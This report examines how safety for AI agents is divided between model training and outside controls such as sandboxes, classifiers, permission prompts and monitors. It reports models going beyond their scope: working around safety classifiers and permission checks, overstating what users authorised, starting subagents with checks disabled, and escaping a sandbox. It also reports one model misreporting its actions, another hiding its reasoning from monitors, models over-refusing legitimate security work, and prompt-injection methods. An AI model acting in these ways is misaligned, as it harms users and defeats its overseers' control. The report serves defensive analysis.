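# How AI developers and deploying firms divide responsibility for agent safety between the model and the software around it

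## The parts of an AI agent and who runs each one

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent repeatedly plans, acts and takes in the result until it has finished or needs to ask something. It may read files, send messages, run code or spend money along the way. The protections that keep it from doing harm come partly from the model's training and partly from the software and settings around the model, such as permissions, filters and limits on what the agent can reach. Often one company trains the model, another writes the software around it and a third deploys the agent. This raises the questions of which protections belong in the model, which belong outside it, and who is responsible for each.

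### One expense claim, four components

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks Anthropic's model, Claude, to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads the amount and vendor from a photo of each receipt, chooses a category and enters the claim in the employer's expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may not have the cap amount, and may stop to check with the employee whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive.

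Anthropic divides such an agent into four components. The model does the reasoning, such as reading the receipt and picking the next step. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and context, passes on its tool calls (requests to use a program or service), and can check or block them. In the expense case, the instructions might require the model to flag anything over a hundred dollars, or to wait for the user's confirmation before submitting a claim. Tools are the services the agent can call, here the expense software and perhaps email. Without them, the model can read a receipt but cannot file it. The environment is the machine, files, networks and accounts that the agent can reach. An agent on a company laptop can reach different data, with different stakes, than the same agent on a personal phone.

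Protections can act at several points in this chain. Suppose the employee asks the agent to alter the date on a restaurant bill so that it falls within the trip. The model may decline because of its training, which is called a refusal and requires no other software. Checks outside the model that filter inputs, outputs or actions are called guardrails. One common guardrail is a classifier, a separate model that classifies inputs or actions as safe or unsafe. It might scan the receipts before the main model reads them, or the finished claim before it is submitted. A permission prompt comes at the moment of action, when the harness holds the submission for the employee's approval. In Claude's own apps, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an employee could let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval for every claim.

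Underneath all of these there may be a sandbox, an isolated space where the operating system or infrastructure limits which files and networks a program can reach. If the sandbox allows access only to the receipts folder and the expense system, the agent cannot open the payroll folder, even if the model tries to.

Much of this machinery exists because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, a hotel could print a line in pale grey at the foot of its invoice, telling any AI system that reads it to file the bill under "training" instead of "lodging". The employee never notices the line, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the employee's request. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) explains that current language models do not rigorously separate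 the two. A misfiled hotel bill does little damage, but the same method could make an agent with access to email send the employee's messages to a stranger.

The damage from a model's failure depends heavily on what surrounds the model. In a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) compares a model that follows an injected instruction inside a tight sandbox with the same model doing so with wide file access and a store of credentials. The model fails identically in both cases, but the consequences are very different. Anthropic concludes that the harness and the environment, more than the model, determine what an agent can do once something has gone wrong. This conclusion is convenient for a company that sells models to firms running their own environments, but it is hard to dispute, and it also gives Anthropic responsibility for the harnesses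 it supplies.

### Fixed rules and trained judgement

A sandbox is a deterministic control, a fixed rule that gives the same result whatever the model outputs. Refusals and classifiers are probabilistic controls, which can make errors.

In Google's approach, a program called a policy engine applies fixed rules. It runs outside the model and intercepts each action before it happens. In a shopping example from Díaz and colleagues, the engine checks each purchase the agent attempts against rules that people wrote in advance. It blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Rules can also depend on what the agent has just done. For example, if the agent has processed data from a known suspicious source, the engine can stop it from sending external emails unless the user explicitly approves. Engineers can test these rules, auditors can read them, and text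 the agent reads, such as a hotel invoice, can't raise the spending limit.

Permission prompts fall in between. A fixed rule can trigger the prompt, but a person answers it, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts.

One probabilistic defense is adversarial training, in which developers show the model many examples of attacks and train it to ignore or flag the malicious instructions. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that produce the harmful result. NIST describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model.

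Newer models resist prompt injection far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports figures from the Opus 5 system card, the document Anthropic released with the model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. In 129 test scenarios, no attack succeeded against browser agents using Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after fifteen attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

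These results are very good, but they don't guarantee safety. Even if the 129 scenarios were independent random draws, which is a generous assumption, a true attack success rate of about 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks roughly one time in twenty. Attackers also choose their attacks rather than drawing them at random. A firm whose agent reads thousands of documents from strangers has to plan for an attack that succeeds.

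A fixed rule takes no account of why the agent is acting, so not everything important should be a fixed rule. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a document and then sends an email. The agent may be summarising the document for a colleague, as asked, or leaking it, and a simple rule treats both cases the same way.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that finds the firm's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and amount may be within the rules, but renewal commits the firm to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. An employee would recognise a new commitment and take it to someone senior, while conventional payment software would stop because the action falls outside its rules. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its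 task and require separate approval for new commitments. This helps only if someone has defined in advance what counts as a new commitment.

Anthropic lists similar cases in which nobody attacks the agent and nothing malfunctions. A user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and all emails from a certain person. The agent deletes both sets, but the user meant only last month's emails from that person. Another agent has no email access, so it sends a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A third, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters that it was allowed to read. Each agent stays within its permissions. NIST's standard definition of a cybersecurity incident depends on whether an event occurs "without lawful authority", and Anthropic points out that these agents arguably had that authority, since the user granted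 the access.

Here safety depends partly on the model's judgement. Developers train models to stop and ask when a request is unclear. Anthropic reports that Claude asks the user a clarifying question in 16.4% of turns on the hardest tasks, and less than half as often on very simple ones. It adds that Claude may not always stop at the right moments. Whether an action is serious also often depends on facts about the deployment that the model has no access to, and training cannot remove this limit. For example, deleting a database may be routine or disastrous, depending on whether it is a test copy.

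Several companies that sell or run agent infrastructure nonetheless want enforcement moved out of the model. In *Agent harness engineering*, written for the software company Red Hat, Shaket (2026) expects capabilities to move into the model while permissions, sandboxing and policy stay in infrastructure. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, reports that Microsoft took this approach with its Azure SRE Agent. Human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while standing credentials (access that stays valid all the time) kept it autonomous but raised the risk, so Microsoft moved control into the runtime, the software in which the agent operates. Red Hat and Microsoft both sell infrastructure, so they have a commercial interest in this approach.

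Perplexity, an AI search company that runs agents for millions of users, prefers to combine protections in the model with sandboxed execution, and to reserve deterministic rules for the actions with the most serious consequences (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*). That seems the more defensible position. Hard limits suit losses that a firm considers unacceptable and can describe in advance, while the model's trained judgement has to cover situations for which nobody wrote a rule. The right boundary between the two varies between deployments, so it matters a good deal who sets it.

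### Who runs what

Four parties matter most. The model developer trains the model. The harness provider, which may be the same company, supplies the harness. The deploying firm, which laws often call the "deployer", puts the agent to work on its own systems or for its customers. The user gives the agent its task and often grants some of its permissions. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry brief, adds companies that make tools, and outsiders such as the merchants and websites an agent deals with.

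None of the four controls everything. A developer can change what the model learns but cannot see a customer's network. The deploying firm chooses which accounts and folders the agent can open but usually cannot change the model. The Forum's brief proposes that security guidance give each party instructions about the layers it can change. How well that works depends on who owns which layers, and there are three common arrangements.

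In the first, one company supplies both the model and the harness. Anthropic does this for Claude Code, its coding agent, and Claude Cowork, the product in the expense example. OpenAI does it for agents that run inside a customer's ChatGPT workspace. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the deploying firm's administrators still control who may build and use agents, and they govern access through the same roles, apps and connectors (links to outside services) that they already manage for ChatGPT.

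In the second arrangement, a third party builds the harness around another developer's model. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, mentions the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus. The harness provider decides what instructions the model receives and when a person has to approve an action. But it did not train the model to refuse requests, and it may only be able to find out how a new version behaves by testing it.

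In the third arrangement, the deploying firm builds its own harness. InfoQ's *The Agent Harness* builds the same finance assistant twice, once on a managed harness from Amazon's cloud division and once with LangChain, a software library for building agents, and a separate gateway for access to models. The two versions differ in engineering effort, how easily the firm can move to another provider, and who keeps the system running. A firm that builds its own harness can put an approval step wherever it likes, but it is also responsible if it forgets one.

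Suppose the expense agent submits a wrong claim without asking for confirmation. Under the first arrangement, the supplier may have left confirmation off by default, or the employer may have changed the setting. Under the second, the employer can also question the harness provider, which may reply that the model did not follow a clear instruction. Under the third, the employer wrote the instruction itself, so it can complain only about the model.

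Real systems mix these patterns. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report by Liu, describes a benchmark in which researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 inside Anthropic's Claude Code. A harness can run on an employee's laptop while it sends prompts and file contents to a model on the developer's servers. It can also run on a provider's servers and access the firm's network through a connector. OpenAI says that a connector the customer manages remains the customer's, even when a remote agent makes the request.

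A firm that buys any of these parts needs evidence, preferably from an independent party, that a system is as safe as claimed. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that companies tested agents by their own methods and that no independent party had verified any of the tests.

### Where the harness ends

"Harness" is a recent term, and people who use it disagree about what it covers. In its March 2026 submission to NIST, Anthropic described it as a wrapper that manages prompts, formats tool calls and keeps the model working in a loop, and treated the sandbox as part of the environment. In April, the company defined it as the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. The Frontier Model Forum's brief is less consistent. A footnote assigns everything except the model's reasoning to the harness, while the main text lists guardrails and tools as separate layers beside it.

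Liu defines the harness broadly, to include permission policies, approval gates and the choice of sandbox. Liu uses "environment" to mean the files, browsers and databases the agent acts on. OpenAI, by contrast, warns in its guide that a harness does not by itself provide isolation or sandboxing.

The disagreement may affect which company is held responsible for a failure. If an agent gets into the payroll folder because someone left the sandbox open, that could count as a harness failure under Liu's scheme but would count as an environment failure under Anthropic's submission.

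From here on, this report uses "harness" in the narrower sense, to mean the software that gives the model its instructions and context, passes on its tool calls, and can check or block them. The harness includes the permission prompts and rules it applies. The sandbox is part of the environment, even when the harness switches it on, because the operating system or infrastructure enforces it. A company that ships a harness with a preconfigured sandbox therefore also supplies part of the environment, and a customer who later loosens that sandbox changes the environment, not the harness.

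## What system cards say is trained into the model

The system card a developer publishes with a model is usually the fullest public account of how the model behaves before a customer adds anything to it. It also gives some idea of which risks the developer tried to remove through training and which it left to software outside the model.

Anthropic's most capable models illustrate this split. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access.

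The safeguards that separate them are classifiers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable's classifiers block penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), exploit writing, and most biology research tasks. An older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic therefore doesn't rely on the model's own refusals in these two fields, and it can relax the block for a vetted customer without retraining anything.

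Anthropic uses both training and outside checks against prompt injection. Its *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes "probes" that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. Auto mode, the default permission setting in Claude Code, adds a classifier that can block the model's actions, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

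OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release lists three layers against cyber abuse: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection of abusers. OpenAI also uses a monitor for agents that exceed their instructions. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the monitor inspects an agent's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, such as unauthorised access to sensitive information or destructive changes that the user didn't request. It can pause or stop the agent.

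Google took the same position in 2025, when it published *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (Google DeepMind, 2025) and a white paper on protecting Gemini 2.5 from prompt injection. Its researchers had used automated attacks that adapted to each defense, and these defeated the baseline protections. They concluded that robustness would need defenses at every layer, from the model through the application to the serving hardware (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

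OpenAI's 2025 cards for its Codex coding models separated the model's protections from the product's more explicitly. The September addendum on GPT-5-Codex listed safety training against harmful tasks and prompt injection as model-specific mitigations, and the sandbox and configurable network access as product-specific ones. The November card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max kept this division. A firm that planned to run the model in another company's harness could therefore see which protections it would lose.

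OpenAI's 2026 account still separates trained refusals from system-level protections, but those protections now rely much more on judgement. Unlike a sandbox, a monitor has to judge whether an action fits the user's instructions, so it can make mistakes.

### What the training rewards

Training a model to refuse malicious requests can also make it refuse legitimate ones, because the same request, such as one to scan a network, may come from an attacker or from the firm's own security team. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones. It was quicker to raise concerns, for instance by asking what a piece of software was for before writing it.

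To resist prompt injection, a model has to learn which instructions take priority. The best-known method comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI. They ranked the developer's system message above the user's message, and both above text that a tool returns. Then they generated training examples in which lower-ranked text either fitted the higher-ranked instructions or conflicted with them. The model learned to follow text that fitted, and to respond as if it had never seen text that conflicted. In the expense example, the hotel's hidden line about "training" costs arrives through a tool, so it should carry no authority.

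Ranking instructions by source doesn't help when the doubtful instruction comes from the user. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. An employee who tells the agent that the finance director has approved an exception may well be lying, but the model is supposed to obey that employee.

The system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is unusually concrete about how the model was trained to avoid destructive actions. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to destroy data when they came across edits a user had made while they were working. So during training it added a second model that played the user and made conflicting edits, and it rewarded the coding model for leaving those edits alone. This training teaches a specific and valuable habit, but the model can't learn from it which database is live.

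Anthropic also trains Claude to handle ambiguous requests, using scenarios in which the right course is unclear and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude's constitution, the document of values that Anthropic uses in training, likewise favours raising concerns, asking for clarification or declining to proceed. Claude asks more questions on harder tasks than on simple ones, as Anthropic hoped, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. A model that stopped at every doubt would be safe but nearly useless, so the developer has to choose how readily it stops, and a customer may want a different balance.

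### How often the model refuses

To test refusals in Claude Code, Anthropic wrote 61 malicious requests, such as to create malware or software for secretly monitoring someone, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as to test a website for vulnerabilities. It ran each request ten times with Claude Code's usual tools and instructions, but without the extra safeguards that may apply in the released product.

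Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the 610 malicious runs and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 helped with more of the permitted runs (99.7%) but refused only 83.6% of the malicious ones.

The order reversed when the models controlled a computer directly. Anthropic gave them 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of them, and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. A model's refusal rate with one set of tools is therefore a poor guide to its rate with another.

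Neither test has a matching run with the product's safeguards switched on. The figures describe the model with Anthropic's standard set-up, so it is unclear how many of the remaining requests the classifiers would have caught. They do show that a determined person can get past the model's refusals, since someone who is refused can try again.

### Prompt injection with and without outside checks

Anthropic publishes more useful comparisons for prompt injection. One uses a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models in public competitions, applied in 37 scenarios. After fifteen attempts, the attack success rate was 1.0% against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5, and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best-performing model from another developer. Anthropic's models ran without their specific defenses against prompt injection, while the other models may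 have had some.

The 4.8% attack success rate is more than double the 2.0% reported in Opus 5's own system card, but the benchmark has since gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. An attack success rate applies only to the set of attacks tested, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security.

It therefore also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from its failures and improves its attacks. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios and allows 200 attempts at each. For browser agents, Anthropic used attacks that its testers developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, with ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. The results for Fable 5.1 follow.

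| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attack success without outside checks | Attack success with them | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40, falling to 18 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40, falling to 36 |
| Computer use, Shade attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 in both |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110, falling to 0 |

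The outside checks were the probes in the coding and computer-use tests, and the whole of auto mode in the browser test.

The stronger coding attacker succeeded in about 569 of every 1,000 attempts without the probes and 128 with them. The two runs differed only in the probes, so by this measure, software outside the model stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

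But most of those 569 successes are weak evidence about Fable 5.1. The cyber-misuse classifier was active in both runs and handed about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8. In the run without probes, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. By simple division, attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

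One control outside the model exposed a weaker model to the attacker, and another then prevented most of the damage. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and is working on how its classifiers interact. Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 requests it answered, but this doesn't prove that it would have resisted the others, because the classifier didn't select those requests at random. Still, the comparison doesn't show that Fable 5.1 itself fails 57% of the time and that the probes prevent most of those failures.

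This problem may be smaller in Fable 5.2. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, its cybersecurity classifiers blocked about 60% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's did, so fewer requests should pass to Opus 4.8.

How much the probes help also depends on the model. Against the stronger coding attacker, they cut the attack success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% for Opus 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was by far the most robust of Anthropic's models in this test without probes, but Fable 5.1 was the most robust with them. A firm whose own harness lacks such probes could easily choose the wrong model if it relied on the figures for Anthropic's products.

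In the browser test, 29 of 1,100 attack attempts succeeded without outside checks, 21 of them through a fallback model. None succeeded with auto mode on. This is the card's strongest evidence for layered protection, since the model resisted the great majority of attacks and the product stopped the rest. In computer use, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded whether or not the probes were on, so the probes had no measurable effect.

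In Anthropic's stronger coding test, an attacker given 200 tries per scenario succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios, even with the probes on. Anthropic describes the test as highly permissive because real attackers usually can't train on the exact system they mean to attack, and repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. Those points are fair, but the card also notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so repeated attempts take little effort. A firm that could not tolerate even one success would need a stronger safeguard, such as a sandbox with no connection to the outside.

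### Actions that nobody requested

There is less published evidence on destructive and unauthorised actions, and more of it compares models with earlier ones. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and workplace settings and found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and possibly destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions or actions that lose data. This is encouraging, but without an absolute rate, a deploying firm cannot use the result to estimate its losses.

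Some of Anthropic's evidence comes from its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 before release. Monitoring caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started subagents, copies of itself that handle part of a task, with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic puts these cases at fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judges that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. During outside testing, the model also exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated low severity.

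These cases matter for the division of responsibility because the permission checks and the sandbox are supposed to work whatever the model does. If a sandbox has a flaw, its protection depends on the model being disinclined to exploit that flaw. A harness provider that relies on permission checks also relies, to some extent, on the model not looking for ways around them.

Training can reduce a model's tendency to escape sandboxes. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 showed less of this tendency in controlled tests. Anthropic also seems to be giving the subject more space in its system cards. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the 5.2 system card, includes separate sections on sandbox escapes and on publishing harmful content to public software registries. The 5.1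 card had no separate section on either.

Monitors also depend on the model. OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports findings that led it to investigate how far such monitoring will keep working as models improve, and argues for auditing methods that go beyond reading the reasoning. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, training a more capable model can weaken an outside control even if nobody changes the control.

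### The model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests. It "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Users had been due to get the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October, and it would have carried out more complex tasks there with less human help (*OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, The News International, 2026).

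Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave The Wall Street Journal the reasons for scrapping Astra 6.1. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of whether it accurately reported its actions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls this a potentially dangerous combination.

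OpenAI could have tried to compensate for these faults outside the model, for example by releasing it with narrower permissions and more approval prompts. ChatGPT and Codex are its own products, so it controlled the harness, and it already had a monitor that could stop an agent. But a model meant to work with less human help is much less appealing if a person has to approve every step. And when an agent misreports what it has done, a reviewer may approve work that was never done or miss actions the agent didn't report.

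This explanation is an inference from the two evaluations, but it is clear enough that a developer with an unusually large set of outside controls judged them insufficient to make a poorly aligned model fit for release. That decision is hard to reconcile with the view that safety can move almost entirely into infrastructure.

OpenAI also made the decision alone. Jackson gives the company credit for it but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Developers don't share a standard for release, either. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 even though its automated audit had found slightly more misaligned behavior in it than in Opus 5. The two companies use different tests, so we can't tell from these results which of them was stricter. A deploying firm has even less information, since it sees only the models that passed.

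### What a customer cannot learn from a card

Anthropic and OpenAI test their models mainly in their own harnesses or in environments built for testing. A customer's instructions, tools and permissions will differ, and even small differences can matter. Without probes, attacks on Opus 5 in the computer-use test succeeded in 0.18% of attempts when the model reasoned before answering and in 3.57%, about twenty times as often, when it did not. Gray Swan got this setting wrong in earlier tests because a change in the default behavior of Anthropic's API had turned reasoning on in runs that were supposed to go without it, and earlier system cards included the mislabelled results.

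Instructions in the system prompt also have a measurable effect. In a test of conversation rather than agents, Anthropic assessed Fable 5.1's answers to risky requests about disordered eating. Without a system prompt, which is where developers using Anthropic's programming interface start, 95.69% of the answers were harmless. On Claude.ai, with Anthropic's system prompt, 99.43% were. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress.

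Customers also can't assume that instructions that worked with one model will work with the next. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that the model behaves differently from earlier ones in a few ways, and has sections on approval rules in a system prompt, caution that builds up, and instructions written for earlier models. An employer that requires its expense agent to wait for confirmation before submitting a claim may have written that rule for an older model. No system card contains a success rate for that rule with that employer's expense software and shared drive, so the employer has to test the combination itself, and again whenever the model changes.

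## Claude Code: from approval prompts to an automatic checker

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Because Anthropic supplies both the model and the harness, it also chooses what happens by default when the model proposes a command. Until August 2026, Claude Code normally stopped and asked the user. Now it sends most risky commands to a classifier, so Anthropic's software makes a decision the customer used to make.

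### How the default changed

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed permission to change a file or run most commands. A few harmless commands, such as one that displays a file, ran without a prompt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that constantly clicking to approve actions slowed developers down and led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

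Anthropic's first remedy, in October 2025, was a sandbox. The operating system stops a command, and any program the command starts, from changing files outside the project folder or connecting to unapproved internet addresses. Both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the user's access keys, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

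But users have to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and it blocks access that some tasks need. Users who wanted neither prompts nor a sandbox could start Claude Code with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting, which turned off the permission checks.

Anthropic launched auto mode for these users in March 2026. The company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as a middle path between constant prompts and no checks. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, it began as a research preview on the Team plan, where an administrator had to approve it first. In June, Anthropic extended it to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

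On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, so their administrators would have time to review the change (Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)).

That exception has since ended. Anthropic's current documentation lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan, including Enterprise, for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports the same, based on a check of the software on November 12. Manual mode, which uses approval prompts, is still the starting mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and for automated runs with no person present. Any firm can choose a different default.

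Anthropic is changing its other Claude products separately. In October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default.

### Why prompts failed

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's August figures, up from an earlier 93%. Most commands are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. More tellingly, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They evidently do object when asked about a whole task, but a developer may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day.

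Many users had also removed some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands (text commands that run programs). At least 43% of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything in practice, such as one covering any Python program. And 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

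The best argument for auto mode is that, without a classifier, these users would realistically have had no check at all. That argument holds even if the classifier is no better than a careful person.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to reduce interruptions, since an agent that works for hours without stopping is easier to sell. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though these customers may have been more productive anyway.

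### One command in auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log of internal incidents. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a code repository. Claude listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

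Claude Code first compares the delete command with the permission rules that the user and the employer have set. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule usually lets it run without review. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one that permits every shell command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests, still apply.

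If no rule applies, Claude Code automatically approves read-only actions and edits to most files in the project folder. Anthropic reasons that developers can review and undo such edits through version control. A command that deletes branches on a shared server fits neither category, so it goes to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except for simple lookups) and the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic withholds Claude's own explanations because Claude might produce a persuasive excuse, for example that the user had already approved a deletion. It also withholds tool results because injected instructions usually arrive there.

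In the branch example, the classifier receives the vague request and the delete command, but not the list of branches that Claude found. If Claude names a branch that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether Claude found it or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against prompt injection. Claude Code supplies some of the missing information itself. For instance, before running a command that could discard unsaved work in a repository, it checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier.

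The launch version of the classifier worked in two stages. A fast filter first gave a yes-or-no answer, erring towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the classifier reviewed the same material and reasoned through the decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 cases from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The filter alone missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to.

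A request to "clean up old branches" does not clearly authorise deleting branches from a shared server, so the classifier should block the deletion. This is a soft denial, and the user can lift it by naming the action and its target. The approval normally covers only that action. The user can also add restrictions in conversation, such as "don't push", but the classifier finds them by rereading the conversation, so they can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must be guaranteed.

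Auto mode treats sending code or secrets to an outside destination as a hard denial, meaning that no message from the user can lift it. Anyone who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. The control is still probabilistic, because the classifier has to recognise a leak in order to block it.

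When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Neither users nor administrators can change these limits. In automated runs there is usually nobody to ask. At launch, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit. Now it only refuses the blocked action and Claude keeps working, so the limit is a weaker safeguard in these runs.

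The probes that scan tool results are a separate check. If one finds a suspected injection in the list of branches, for example, it adds a warning but leaves the text in place for Claude to read.

### What the classifier cannot see

The classifier can only check the actions that reach it. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version of auto mode on 128 requests with a clear purpose but an unclear target, scope or level of risk, like the request about old branches. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the ones it should have stopped.

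One cause was that the classifier didn't review edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file directly. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

These rates come from deliberately difficult requests, so they don't contradict Anthropic's 17% or measure how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since April, but most edits inside the project still skip it.

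Another problem is that the text of a command may not show what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever cleanup steps a project's build file contains. It deletes temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another. The classifier can take account of a script that Claude has just written, because the script appears in Claude's tool calls, but it doesn't see the contents of a script that already existed.

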